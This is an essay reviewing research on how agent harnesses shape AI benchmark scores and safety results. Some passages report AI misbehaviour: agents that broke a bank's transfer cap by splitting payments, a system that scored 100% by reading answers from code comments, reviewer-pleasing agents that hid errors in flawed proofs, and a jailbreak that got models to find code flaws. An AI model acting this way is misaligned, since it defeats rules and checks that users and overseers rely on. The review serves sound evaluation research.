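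Buchanan and colleagues then extended the time limits to up to 32 times their original length, which turns a 15-minute limit into eight hours. The gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to about 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. So most of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed. The same model reached the answer sooner with Codex, and the original limits counted slower runs as failures even when they would have succeeded with more time.

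The original gap still matters to someone who needs a server repaired within 15 minutes, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether an attacker could ever complete a task with GPT-5.4. Under the default limits, timeouts accounted for over half of all failed attempts, ranging from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. The range across products is hard to interpret because Buchanan and colleagues tested different models in different harnesses. At the longest limit, few timeouts remained except among small models, and the agents failed the tasks that were still unsolved for other reasons.

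More reasoning did not make up for the weaker harness on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. More reasoning per move may be a poor substitute for keeping the reasoning from earlier moves. But nobody has published a run with a 32-fold budget in the Standard harness, so enough computation could also close part of this gap.

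### How a harness can reverse a ranking

Changing the harness can reverse a ranking only if some models gain more from the change than others. The following invented numbers show how this works.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Model B | 50 | 78 | 64 |
| Average | 55 | 71 | 63 |

Model A wins by 10 points in harness X, and model B wins by 14 in harness Y. Three quantities describe the table:

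model effect = 64 − 62 = 2

harness effect = 71 − 55 = 16

interaction = (78 − 50) − (64 − 60) = 24

The model effect is B's average lead over A. The harness effect is the average gain from switching from X to Y. The interaction is how much more B gains from the switch than A does. B's lead in a particular harness is

lead of B = model effect ± ½ × interaction

with the minus sign for X (2 − 12 = −10) and the plus sign for Y (2 + 12 = 14). The ranking therefore reverses whenever half the interaction is larger than the model effect. The harness effect does not appear in the formula at all, so a large one says nothing about whether a leaderboard has its models in the right order.

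An evaluator needs all four cells to calculate these quantities. Someone who tests only A in X and B in Y gets scores of 60 and 78 and may conclude that B is 18 points better, although when both run in the same harness, B leads by at most 14 points in one and trails A in the other.

### A controlled comparison

Starace filled in such a table with real results by running five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Of these questions, 53 came from the easier Level 1 and 86 from Level 2. Each combination of model and harness had three attempts at each question, for a planned total of 6,255 attempts, and 5,907 finished without a technical error. Starace registered the hypotheses and the design in advance.

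The simplest harness was ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model plans the next steps, carries them out with tools, and then judges the answer and asks for more work if necessary. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a plan without tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

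The table gives accuracy at Level 2 for the attempts that finished, with the accuracy in brackets if crashed attempts count as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% (56%) | 85% (70%) | 82% (66%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% (52%) | 75% (62%) | 73% (60%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% (31%) | 53% (43%) | 25% (22%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% (69%) | 75% (75%) | 86% (86%) |
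| GPT-5.5 | 76% (76%) | 78% (78%) | 82% (82%) |

Starace's headline result is a 28-point gain for Opus, from 56% to 84%, after excluding only the crashes caused by the unrecognised error code. If those crashes count as failures, the gain is 14 points. The larger figure is a better estimate of what the harness could do with working software, while the smaller one is closer to what a user would have experienced that week.

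The ranking of Gemini and Opus depends on the harness and on whether crashes count as failures. In ReAct, Gemini leads by 13 points. In planner-actor-rater, Opus leads by 10 points on finished attempts, but Gemini leads by 5 if crashes count as failures. The harnesses also had different tools. Starace left ReAct with its original tools, including an interactive web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. We therefore can't tell how much of Opus's gain came from the loop and how much from the tools.

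The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them shows the effect of the loop more clearly. When the harness changed from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor, Gemini's score rose 11 points and Haiku's fell 28 (or 20, with crashes counted as failures). A statistical test across the whole experiment rejected the hypothesis that the harnesses affected all models equally. Among finished attempts, Opus scored higher than Gemini in one planning harness and lower in the other, but Gemini's lead was only about 4 points and may be due to chance.

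At Level 2, agents also made fewer tool calls when they planned, averaging about 9 per attempt in planner-actor-rater and about 6 in planner-then-executor, compared with 22 in ReAct. After a tool error, agents still reached a correct answer 57% of the time in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-then-executor, compared with 38% in ReAct. Starace suggests that the rater may catch mistakes, or that a written plan may still be usable after a step fails, but tested neither explanation. All five models ran with their reasoning modes off to save money, so the gaps could be different in normal use.

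### Does the model still matter more?

One objection is that the model explains most of the variation in scores, and that harness effects will fade as models improve. Several results support the first claim. Buchanan and colleagues cite a finding by Terminal-Bench's creators that, on average, the harness matters less than the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, found that the same model scored very differently with different harnesses on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but concluded that the data do not support an explanation based on harnesses alone. Leaderboard data are weak evidence either way, because each team picks its own model, harness and settings.

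METR tested this more directly. It measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. Triframe is a METR harness in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. METR then resampled its data many times to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the commercial product may have done worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

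METR checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens by quadrupling its budget to 32 million, which barely changed the result. But the comparison covered only one pair of harnesses per model, and METR describes its versions of Claude Code and Codex as unpolished. It also notes that both products are mostly for work in which a person checks in regularly, while its own tasks run unattended. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, which would be an interaction like the one in the invented example.

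Two other comparisons found modest differences in score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. UK AISI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* documentation lists GPT-5 mini at 31.5% in a ReAct harness and 24.0% in Terminus-2, with standard errors of 5.0 and 2.5 points, so the 7.5-point gap could easily be noise.

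At the other extreme, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites a project called AgentFlow, which found that one model's pass rate on an 89-task terminal benchmark ranged from roughly 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. A range like this compares the best harness with the worst. The average difference between typical harnesses will be much smaller, so a wide range and a small average difference can both be correct.

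The model's share of the variance also depends on which models are compared. Starace does not report shares of variance, but they can be calculated from the Level 2 accuracies. On finished attempts, differences between the five models account for about 72% of the variance, differences between harnesses for 14%, and the interaction for 14%. Without the two smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet, the model's share falls to about 4%, while the harness accounts for 61% and the interaction for 35%. (If crashes count as failures, the model's share falls less, from 89% to 61%.) Haiku scores far below the rest in every harness, so including it greatly increases the model's share. People choosing between products usually compare the leading models, whose scores are close together, so the harness can easily matter more than the model.

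On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of model affected scores more than the harness did, though the harness effect was also large. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Astra's corresponding scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. On average, switching from Sol to Astra added about 58 points and changing the harness added about 34, with the harness change raising Astra's score about 7 points more than Sol's. This comparison is approximate because OpenAI produced the 38.3% itself, and its settings may not match ARC Prize's adapter exactly. Sol's two scores may also come from different sets of games, since they differ by a factor of nearly five while OpenAI's title claims a tripling.

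Many readers saw only the two scores furthest apart in this table, because the comparison that spread after Astra's release was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage printed this comparison without mentioning the harnesses. The two models are 55 points apart in the Standard harness, and the other 37 points of the 92-point difference come from giving Astra a better harness.

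The evidence on whether harness effects shrink as models become more capable is mixed. Epoch AI says the effects are larger for weaker models, which fits its figures of 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 11% for GPT-5. Starace predicted the same pattern but found it only on the easier questions. Excluding crashes from the error code, the gap between the best and worst harness on the easier Level 1 questions was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On the harder Level 2 questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively.

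A likely reason is that a strong model can solve easy questions in any reasonable harness, so a better harness adds little until the questions get harder. If so, the effect fades on each benchmark as models master it and reappears on the next. But strong models vary. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points at Level 2. Astra, which is much stronger than any model Starace tested, gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3.

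### Which harness is the fair one?

The dispute over Sol's score shows that a standard harness may favor some models over others. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, using the same procedure for every company put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage. But Opus 5 has no published score under settings like OpenAI's, so the 38.3% does not prove that Sol is better at ARC-AGI-3.

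François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that evaluators should not use a harness that was built for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, even if they differ between companies, as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost. Epoch AI instead bases the choice of harness on the purpose of the evaluation. A simple standard harness is usually enough to compare models, while finding out what the best systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. Epoch AI also warns that tuning the harness separately for each model risks fitting the harness to the test.

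### Crediting the model with the harness's work

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes an extreme case of tuning. The researchers planted nine security flaws in a small program and built a system around a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop. The full system found all nine flaws. Besides the model, it included conventional software that searched the code for suspicious patterns, test inputs the researchers had written by hand, and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs.

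They then removed the handmade inputs and the pattern search and tested the same model on the same program. The model pointed to two of the nine faulty lines, correctly named the type of flaw for only one of them, and produced no input that triggered any of the nine. In the full system, the handmade inputs and pattern search accounted for seven of the flaws, and another component also found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code. A report that this model "finds 100% of vulnerabilities" would have credited it with results that came almost entirely from ordinary security software.

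The researchers had refined their system against these nine flaws over five versions, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other programs. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers from comments in the code. The difference between the two configurations is better evidence, but it comes from one program and one very small model. The researchers did not test a larger model without the extra components, and they say they are not claiming that systems matter more than models.

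*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* applies the same distinction to a dispute over export controls. In June 2026, a US directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. Anthropic understood the directive to be a response to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also had to accept conditions, such as reporting malicious activity.

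The paper argues that the original finding was about a system (a model, a prompt and a task), while the restriction applied to the model. There was no agreed way to say how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do. Anthropic said that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later drafted a severity scale on which a finding scores zero if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in an equivalent harness, within a reasonable time and without extra expert help.

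The paper says the episode "approximates a natural experiment", which seems too strong. Nobody compared the same model in different harnesses, and the account of what triggered the directive comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. The episode does illustrate that a government can restrict a model without anyone having measured what that model adds.

Restricting access to a model can still be a reasonable precaution, because a developer's tests show only what its own harness could get out of the model, and somebody else may build a better one. The paper acknowledges that its argument supports some caution about releasing models for this reason. It also accepts that restrictions gain time, and that most people could not build a harness like the one that found all nine flaws. But it says this is unlikely to stop state-backed groups or organised criminals, who have the expertise,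 and that anyone can copy a harness once somebody publishes it.

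## Can a system gain abilities that tests of its model would miss?

If an agent gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it would complete a 50-step task in about 36% of attempts. If the harness adds a check that catches and repairs four in five errors, the agent would complete the task in about 82% of attempts. The model has not changed, and testing it on single steps would give 98% in both cases.

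### How small improvements compound

Let p be the chance that the model gets a step right, r the share of its errors that the check repairs, and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent, then

chance of success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

The check cuts the error rate per step from 2% to 0.4%, and the benefit depends heavily on the length of the task.

| Steps | Without the check | With the check |
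| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% |

On a benchmark of 200-step tasks, the agent completes almost none of the tasks without the check and nearly half with it. The check raises the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from about 34 steps to about 173. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly argues that an improvement in a model's per-step accuracy that looks marginal on a short benchmark can greatly increase the length of the tasks the model can complete.

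The calculation assumes that the check never damages correct work. If the check also spoils 1% of the correct steps, success on the 50-step task falls from 82% to about 50%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme example, a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solution takes more than a million moves, so even a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake requires an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves. For each move, MAKER queries the model repeatedly until one answer has enough votes. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, and the system finished without an error. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because, unlike most office or research work, it divides into tiny steps that each have one right answer.

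### When errors are not independent

Errors may come in bunches. Suppose each misunderstanding spoils five steps in a row, but the average error rate per step is still 2%. The errors then fall in fewer attempts, so the agent completes about 82% of 50-step tasks without a check. Adding a check can therefore raise the completion rate by much less than it could if errors were independent.

Errors can also cause more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes an experiment in which models were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they could fail only in carrying out the steps. Their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and they made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. A check might therefore help more than the formula predicts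 if it removes mistakes from that text, and less if it leaves them there.

Toby Ord applied a version of the independence assumption to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His model assumes a constant hazard rate, so an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of a task (in human working time) stays the same throughout. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard rate probably declines as a task goes on.

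Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether an agent's hazard, its rate of failure at each moment, changes during a task. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curve, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from tasks that are easy for their length. Repeated runs are more informative. In Zhao's model, if the hazard is constant, succeeding at a one-hour task twice is as hard as succeeding at a two-hour task once. The horizon for succeeding in four out of four runs should then be four times shorter than the horizon for a single run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Another analysis found that an agent's repeated runs at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

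This could mean that the hazard rises during a task, or that the time a task takes humans only roughly indicates how hard it is for an AI. Zhao says telling these apart would require experiments on the same task at several lengths. The agreement between runs still suggests a limit on the compounding argument, because an agent that fails a task every time may lack something it needs, and a check that fixes random errors won't provide it.

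### New abilities, hidden abilities and scoring effects

A sudden gain can be a new ability, which the model could not show in any set-up without the added component. It can also be an ability the model already had but first showed in a better set-up. Or it can be a gradual improvement that looks sudden because the grader gives no credit for partial success. The 200-step example shows this scoring effect, since a fivefold cut in the error rate raised the score from 2% to 45%.

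*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier dispute over "emergent abilities", in which researchers argued about scoring effects. In 2022, the creators of a large collection of language tasks noticed sudden jumps in scores on some of the tasks, and Jason Wei and colleagues examined such jumps more closely. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jumps depended heavily on the metric, and that a sudden rise on one metric could be smooth on another.

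For example, suppose a model is solving arithmetic problems with five-digit answers. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, and errors in different digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit it gets 17% of the answers right, and at 90% it gets 59%. Giving credit for each digit would have shown steady progress, but the jump in fully correct answers still matters to a customer who can't use a partly correct number.

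Telling a new ability from a hidden one is harder, because nobody can test a model in every possible set-up. The best evidence comes from systems that record the output of each call to a model.

### A system of several models

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes such a system. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and gets two guesses at applying it to a new case. Johan Land, an independent researcher, collected up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some calls presented the puzzle as text, some as a picture, and some asked for a program that would solve it. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read every candidate and its reasoning, and each copy chose two answers. The harness submitted the two answers with the most points.

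The system scored 72.9% in ARC Prize's official test and cost $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, and Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6% at $2.40. The system therefore scored 20 points higher than the better of these two models, at about 20 times the cost. Land also gives 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that score is for another company's system built around the model. Land suspects that failed calls to OpenAI's service inflated the $38.99 figure, since a run on the public puzzles cost half as much.

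Land did not run GPT-5.2 alone with the same budget, but the records of the public run show roughly where the gain came from. At least one candidate answer was right in 144 of the 167 test cases (86%), and the system's final answers were right in 128 (77%). Land reports that the judges solved seven more cases than a simple vote among the candidates would have, and that letting the judges write new answers added one more. A vote alone would therefore have solved about 120 (72%), so most of the gain came from sampling many varied answers and counting them. This breakdown comes from one run, on puzzles that Land had also used to tune the system.

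In 127 of the 128 solved cases, at least one call to a model had already produced the right answer, so the system mostly drew out abilities that the models already had. Success depended heavily on the form of the question. On one puzzle about magnifying a small region, models succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts when given a picture, 1 of 8 when given text, and none of 11 when asked to write a program. An evaluator who asked only for programs would have concluded that the models could not solve it.

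The remaining case comes closest to a new ability. All 29 candidate answers were wrong, but a judge combined correct parts of several into a right answer. Still, a thirtieth attempt might have produced the right answer anyway, and the judge was itself GPT-5.2.

The records also show the limits of voting. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate. On another puzzle, every model assumed that a legend meant the same thing as in the examples, and more candidates with the same assumption would not have helped.

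### A system of several agents

Google's AI co-mathematician is a system in which a coordinator agent divides a mathematical problem into parallel strands. Other agents search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, and reviewer agents send flawed work back. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest level, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, scored 19%. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them.

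Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the parallel strands, the reviews and the tools, but the two tests also allowed different amounts of computation. Epoch AI normally tests models in its own harness, with a Python interpreter and a token limit. The co-mathematician had its own tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem, and its agents could call Gemini Deep Think, a system that uses more computation. So the 29-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of organising agents this way.

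The co-mathematician solved three problems that no previously evaluated system had solved, and failed two that other systems had solved. A geometric tiling question from Google's internal tests shows how an added component can matter. The co-mathematician's agents turned the question into a logic problem, adapted it in several ways and gave it to a standard solver program. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, each called once, tried the far harder approach of answering it by theory alone. Both models could also run code, but their harness made it difficult to develop and test a larger program.

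The reviewers sometimes did harm. When an agent could not fix a flawed argument, the pressure to satisfy the reviewer occasionally led it to write one that was still wrong but whose errors the reviewer could no longer find. Zheng and colleagues describe this as relatively rare. The compounding formula counts such an error as repaired, although it has only been hidden. In other cases, the agents never agreed, and their reasoning got worse with each revision.

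### When more agents help and when they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of organisation from that of computation. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, using up to nine models on each of six benchmarks, for 260 combinations. All designs had the same tools, prompts and limit on total rounds, so a team had to divide among its members the rounds that a single agent could use alone.

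The table gives average scores for four of the benchmarks, with the relative change from the single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | 17.0% (−70%) |

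On SWE-bench Verified, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 2% to 15%. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from that benchmark, so small differences there mean little.

Judging from the execution records, the results seem to differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide among agents. Agents can research different parts of a question about a merger, such as regulatory filings and news, at the same time. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes one agent three turns to look up the recipe, place the material and craft the wall. A team working on the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

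Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, although the best team design still gained a little on Workbench from a baseline of 63%. Land's result is consistent with this finding, even though GPT-5.2 was already above 45% on ARC-AGI-2, because Land used far more computation instead of dividing a fixed amount among agents.

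Teams whose members worked independently, with nobody checking the results, did worst on PlanCraft and web research. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied 17-fold in these teams and about 4-fold in teams with a coordinator, but those figures are estimates of the extra work caused by failed coordination. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did.

### Can model scores forecast agent scores?

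Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways to forecast benchmark scores. The simplest fitted a curve relating scores directly to a model's release date or training compute. The others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a benchmark score. The researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict scores in the next one.

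The best method used release date to estimate a common factor extracted from several benchmarks, and its typical error for the leading models was about 8 percentage points. The error was about 10 points for a method based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and 12.5 points for release date alone.

These errors come from question-and-answer benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues also used the Chatbot Arena method to forecast agent scores, but they had no such test for those forecasts. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, they forecast 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best public harnesses. That 33-point gap is more than three times the error in the earlier test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual scores also differed, from about 33% in their own harness to 62.2% in the best public one. They forecast that agents would reach 90% in about March 2026 with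 the best harnesses and in January 2028 with the simple one, a difference of almost two years of model progress.

A later study did test forecasts of agent scores. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, selected small sets of questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks and used a model's answers to predict its score on four agent benchmarks, including GAIA and SWE-bench Verified. The prediction is a weighted sum,

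predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_C x_C

where each x is the model's score on one question and the weights come from other models with known agent scores. When Song and colleagues left out each of 14 models in turn and predicted it from the rest, the average error was under 4 points. The method also picked the better of two models about 85% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

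Two other studies found weak links between ordinary benchmarks and agent performance. *APTBench* (2025) found that scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU predicted agent performance poorly, possibly because many models now score about equally well on them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* reports that tests of reading long texts correlated only weakly with agent performance across ten models, and hardly at all for coding and tool use. These results are compatible with *PACE*, which chooses the individual questions that best predict agent scores, because a benchmark's average can hide differences that show up on a few of its questions.

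But the weighted sum has no input for the harness, so it would predict a single score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose actual scores were 29 points apart. It also needs agent results from comparable models, so it can place a new model among existing ones but gives no warning about a new kind of system. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. Scores on ordinary benchmarks explained only part of how well agents planned, chose actions and recovered from errors. Adding measurements of those operations improved predictions of overall performance.

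### What would make a jump predictable?

A scoring effect is the easiest jump to predict. When errors are rare and independent, the chance of success is roughly e^(−m), where m is the expected number of unrepaired errors per task. An agent that averages one unrepaired error per task succeeds about 37% of the time, and one that averages 0.2 succeeds about 82% of the time. An evaluator who has measured the error rate per step and the share of errors that a proposed check repairs can estimate the jump before anyone builds the full system. Testing the same task at several lengths would show whether errors are independent enough for the estimate to hold.

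The spread of difficulty in a benchmark matters too. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses a method from exam design, in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

If every task has the same difficulty, an agent's score rises from 12% to 88% as its ability goes from two units below that difficulty to two units above it. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the same improvement raises the score more gradually.

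Evaluators can detect hidden abilities by measuring how often at least one of many attempts is right, even before anyone has invented a better way to choose among them. In Land's public run, this figure was 86% and the final score was 77%, so choosing perfectly would have added about 9 points.

Predictions about teams of agents are less precise. Kim and colleagues' statistical model is much better at choosing a design than at predicting how well the design will do. It picked the best design for 87% of the combinations they had held back, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

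An agent's abilities are hardest to predict from tests of its model when a tool lets the agent solve a problem in a different way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's theoretical attempt at the tiling question did not show how close the model was to solving it with a logic solver. An evaluator would have had to provide the solver and a place to develop the program, then run the test.

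## Does a safe model stay safe when it can act?

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI to transfer $2,000, and the bank limits each transfer to $1,000. A chatbot can explain the limit and decline, but it could not have moved the money anyway, so its answer shows only that it can apply the rule in words. An agent connected to the payment system also has to refrain from making the transfer. It might explain the limit correctly and then send two payments of $1,000.

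Both measurements concern propensity, which is what a model or agent tends to do, rather than ability. A model may know how to break a rule and never do so. Most safety benchmarks score text, and readers often apply the results to agents built on the same model. That is reasonable only if the agent's actions usually match the model's text.

### The same request with and without a payment tool

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran this kind of test in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. The prompts never asked the model to evade the rules. Some were plain requests, while others added an ambiguous description (such as calling the transfer an internal adjustment), some arithmetic, a claim of authority or an emergency.

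Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same prompts and rules in three set-ups: with no tools, with a payment tool that let forbidden transfers through, and with a payment tool that blocked them. Each of the five kinds of request had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,500 runs.

Yu and colleagues counted a speech violation when the model's text recommended something the rules forbid, an attempt when the agent requested a forbidden transfer and the bank blocked it, and an effect when a forbidden transfer went through.

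Without tools, Llama committed no speech violations. Mistral committed them in 2% of the authority requests, 18% of the arithmetic requests and 18% of the emergency requests. Mistral's results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that both models complied perfectly in text. The table shows how often the agents attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when they had the payment tool.

| Request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
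| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous description | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Llama's text predicted its actions very poorly. In text, it never advised breaking the rules, but with the tool it tried to break them in most runs, even on plain requests. Mistral, by contrast, made no forbidden transfers on plain requests. On emergencies, its violation rate was 18% both with and without tools, although the two figures measure different things.

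Yu and colleagues describe a rise in forbidden transfers from 0% to as much as 85%. The design guaranteed the 0%, because a model without tools can't transfer anything. The fair comparison is between Llama's text responses, which had no violations, and its actions on the same prompts, and that gap is still very large.

They also report that Llama had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41% on the arithmetic requests, and they conclude that guardrails hide many attempted violations. But 82 is exactly twice 41, and the 100 runs behind these figures appear to be split evenly between the two banks. If so, Llama attempted violations equally often in both, and half of its attempts failed because half of the runs took place in the bank that blocked them. The general point still holds, because a system with a perfect block would record no forbidden transfers, however often its model tried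 to make one.

The experiment covers one task, and both models are far behind the leading models of 2026. Yu and colleagues designed the prompts as stress tests and expect lower rates in everyday use.

### When a harness lowers, preserves or raises a safety score

A much larger experiment found that some harnesses barely change the average safety score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered the hypotheses in advance, then ran six models on 2,617 questions and analysed 60,112 answers. The questions came from benchmarks on social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses), and refusal (whether a model turns down dangerous requests but not harmless ones).

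Each model answered directly and in three harnesses. One was a simple ReAct loop. In the critic harness, a second copy of the model checked the answer for unsafe or false statements, and the first copy could then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call and combined the results.

The table shows the share of safe answers when the model answered directly, and the percentage-point change in each harness. Gemini's figures exclude the sycophancy questions.

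| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Overall, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

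Much of that loss probably came from missing answer options. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split a question, the calls that worked on the parts almost never received the options. When Gringras put the options back for a test on 200 of the questions, this recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. A company that uses this harness would still get the worse answers, but those answers don't show that the model has become less honest or more biased.

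The critic raised the share of correct answers to questions about common misconceptions from 83.5% to 87.6% and made models slightly less sycophantic. On the bias benchmark, it helped a little when the passage did not contain the answer, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did. In a follow-up experiment, strong instructions to look for bias made models more likely to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage settled the question. An agent with a critic like this may look safer on one benchmark but be less useful on another.

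Gringras calculates that the choice of harness explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But as with ability scores, a harness can have little effect on average and still have a large effect on individual models, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across models barely moved. A company that uses only one of these models needs to know the effect on that model.

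The form of the question also mattered. In a smaller comparison, models avoided sycophancy in 33.7% of answers to multiple-choice questions and 53.3% of answers to open versions of the same questions. GPT-5.2 scored best on the multiple-choice questions and Opus on the open ones. An answer key marked the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open ones, so the 19.6-point gap doesn't come only from the models' behaviour.

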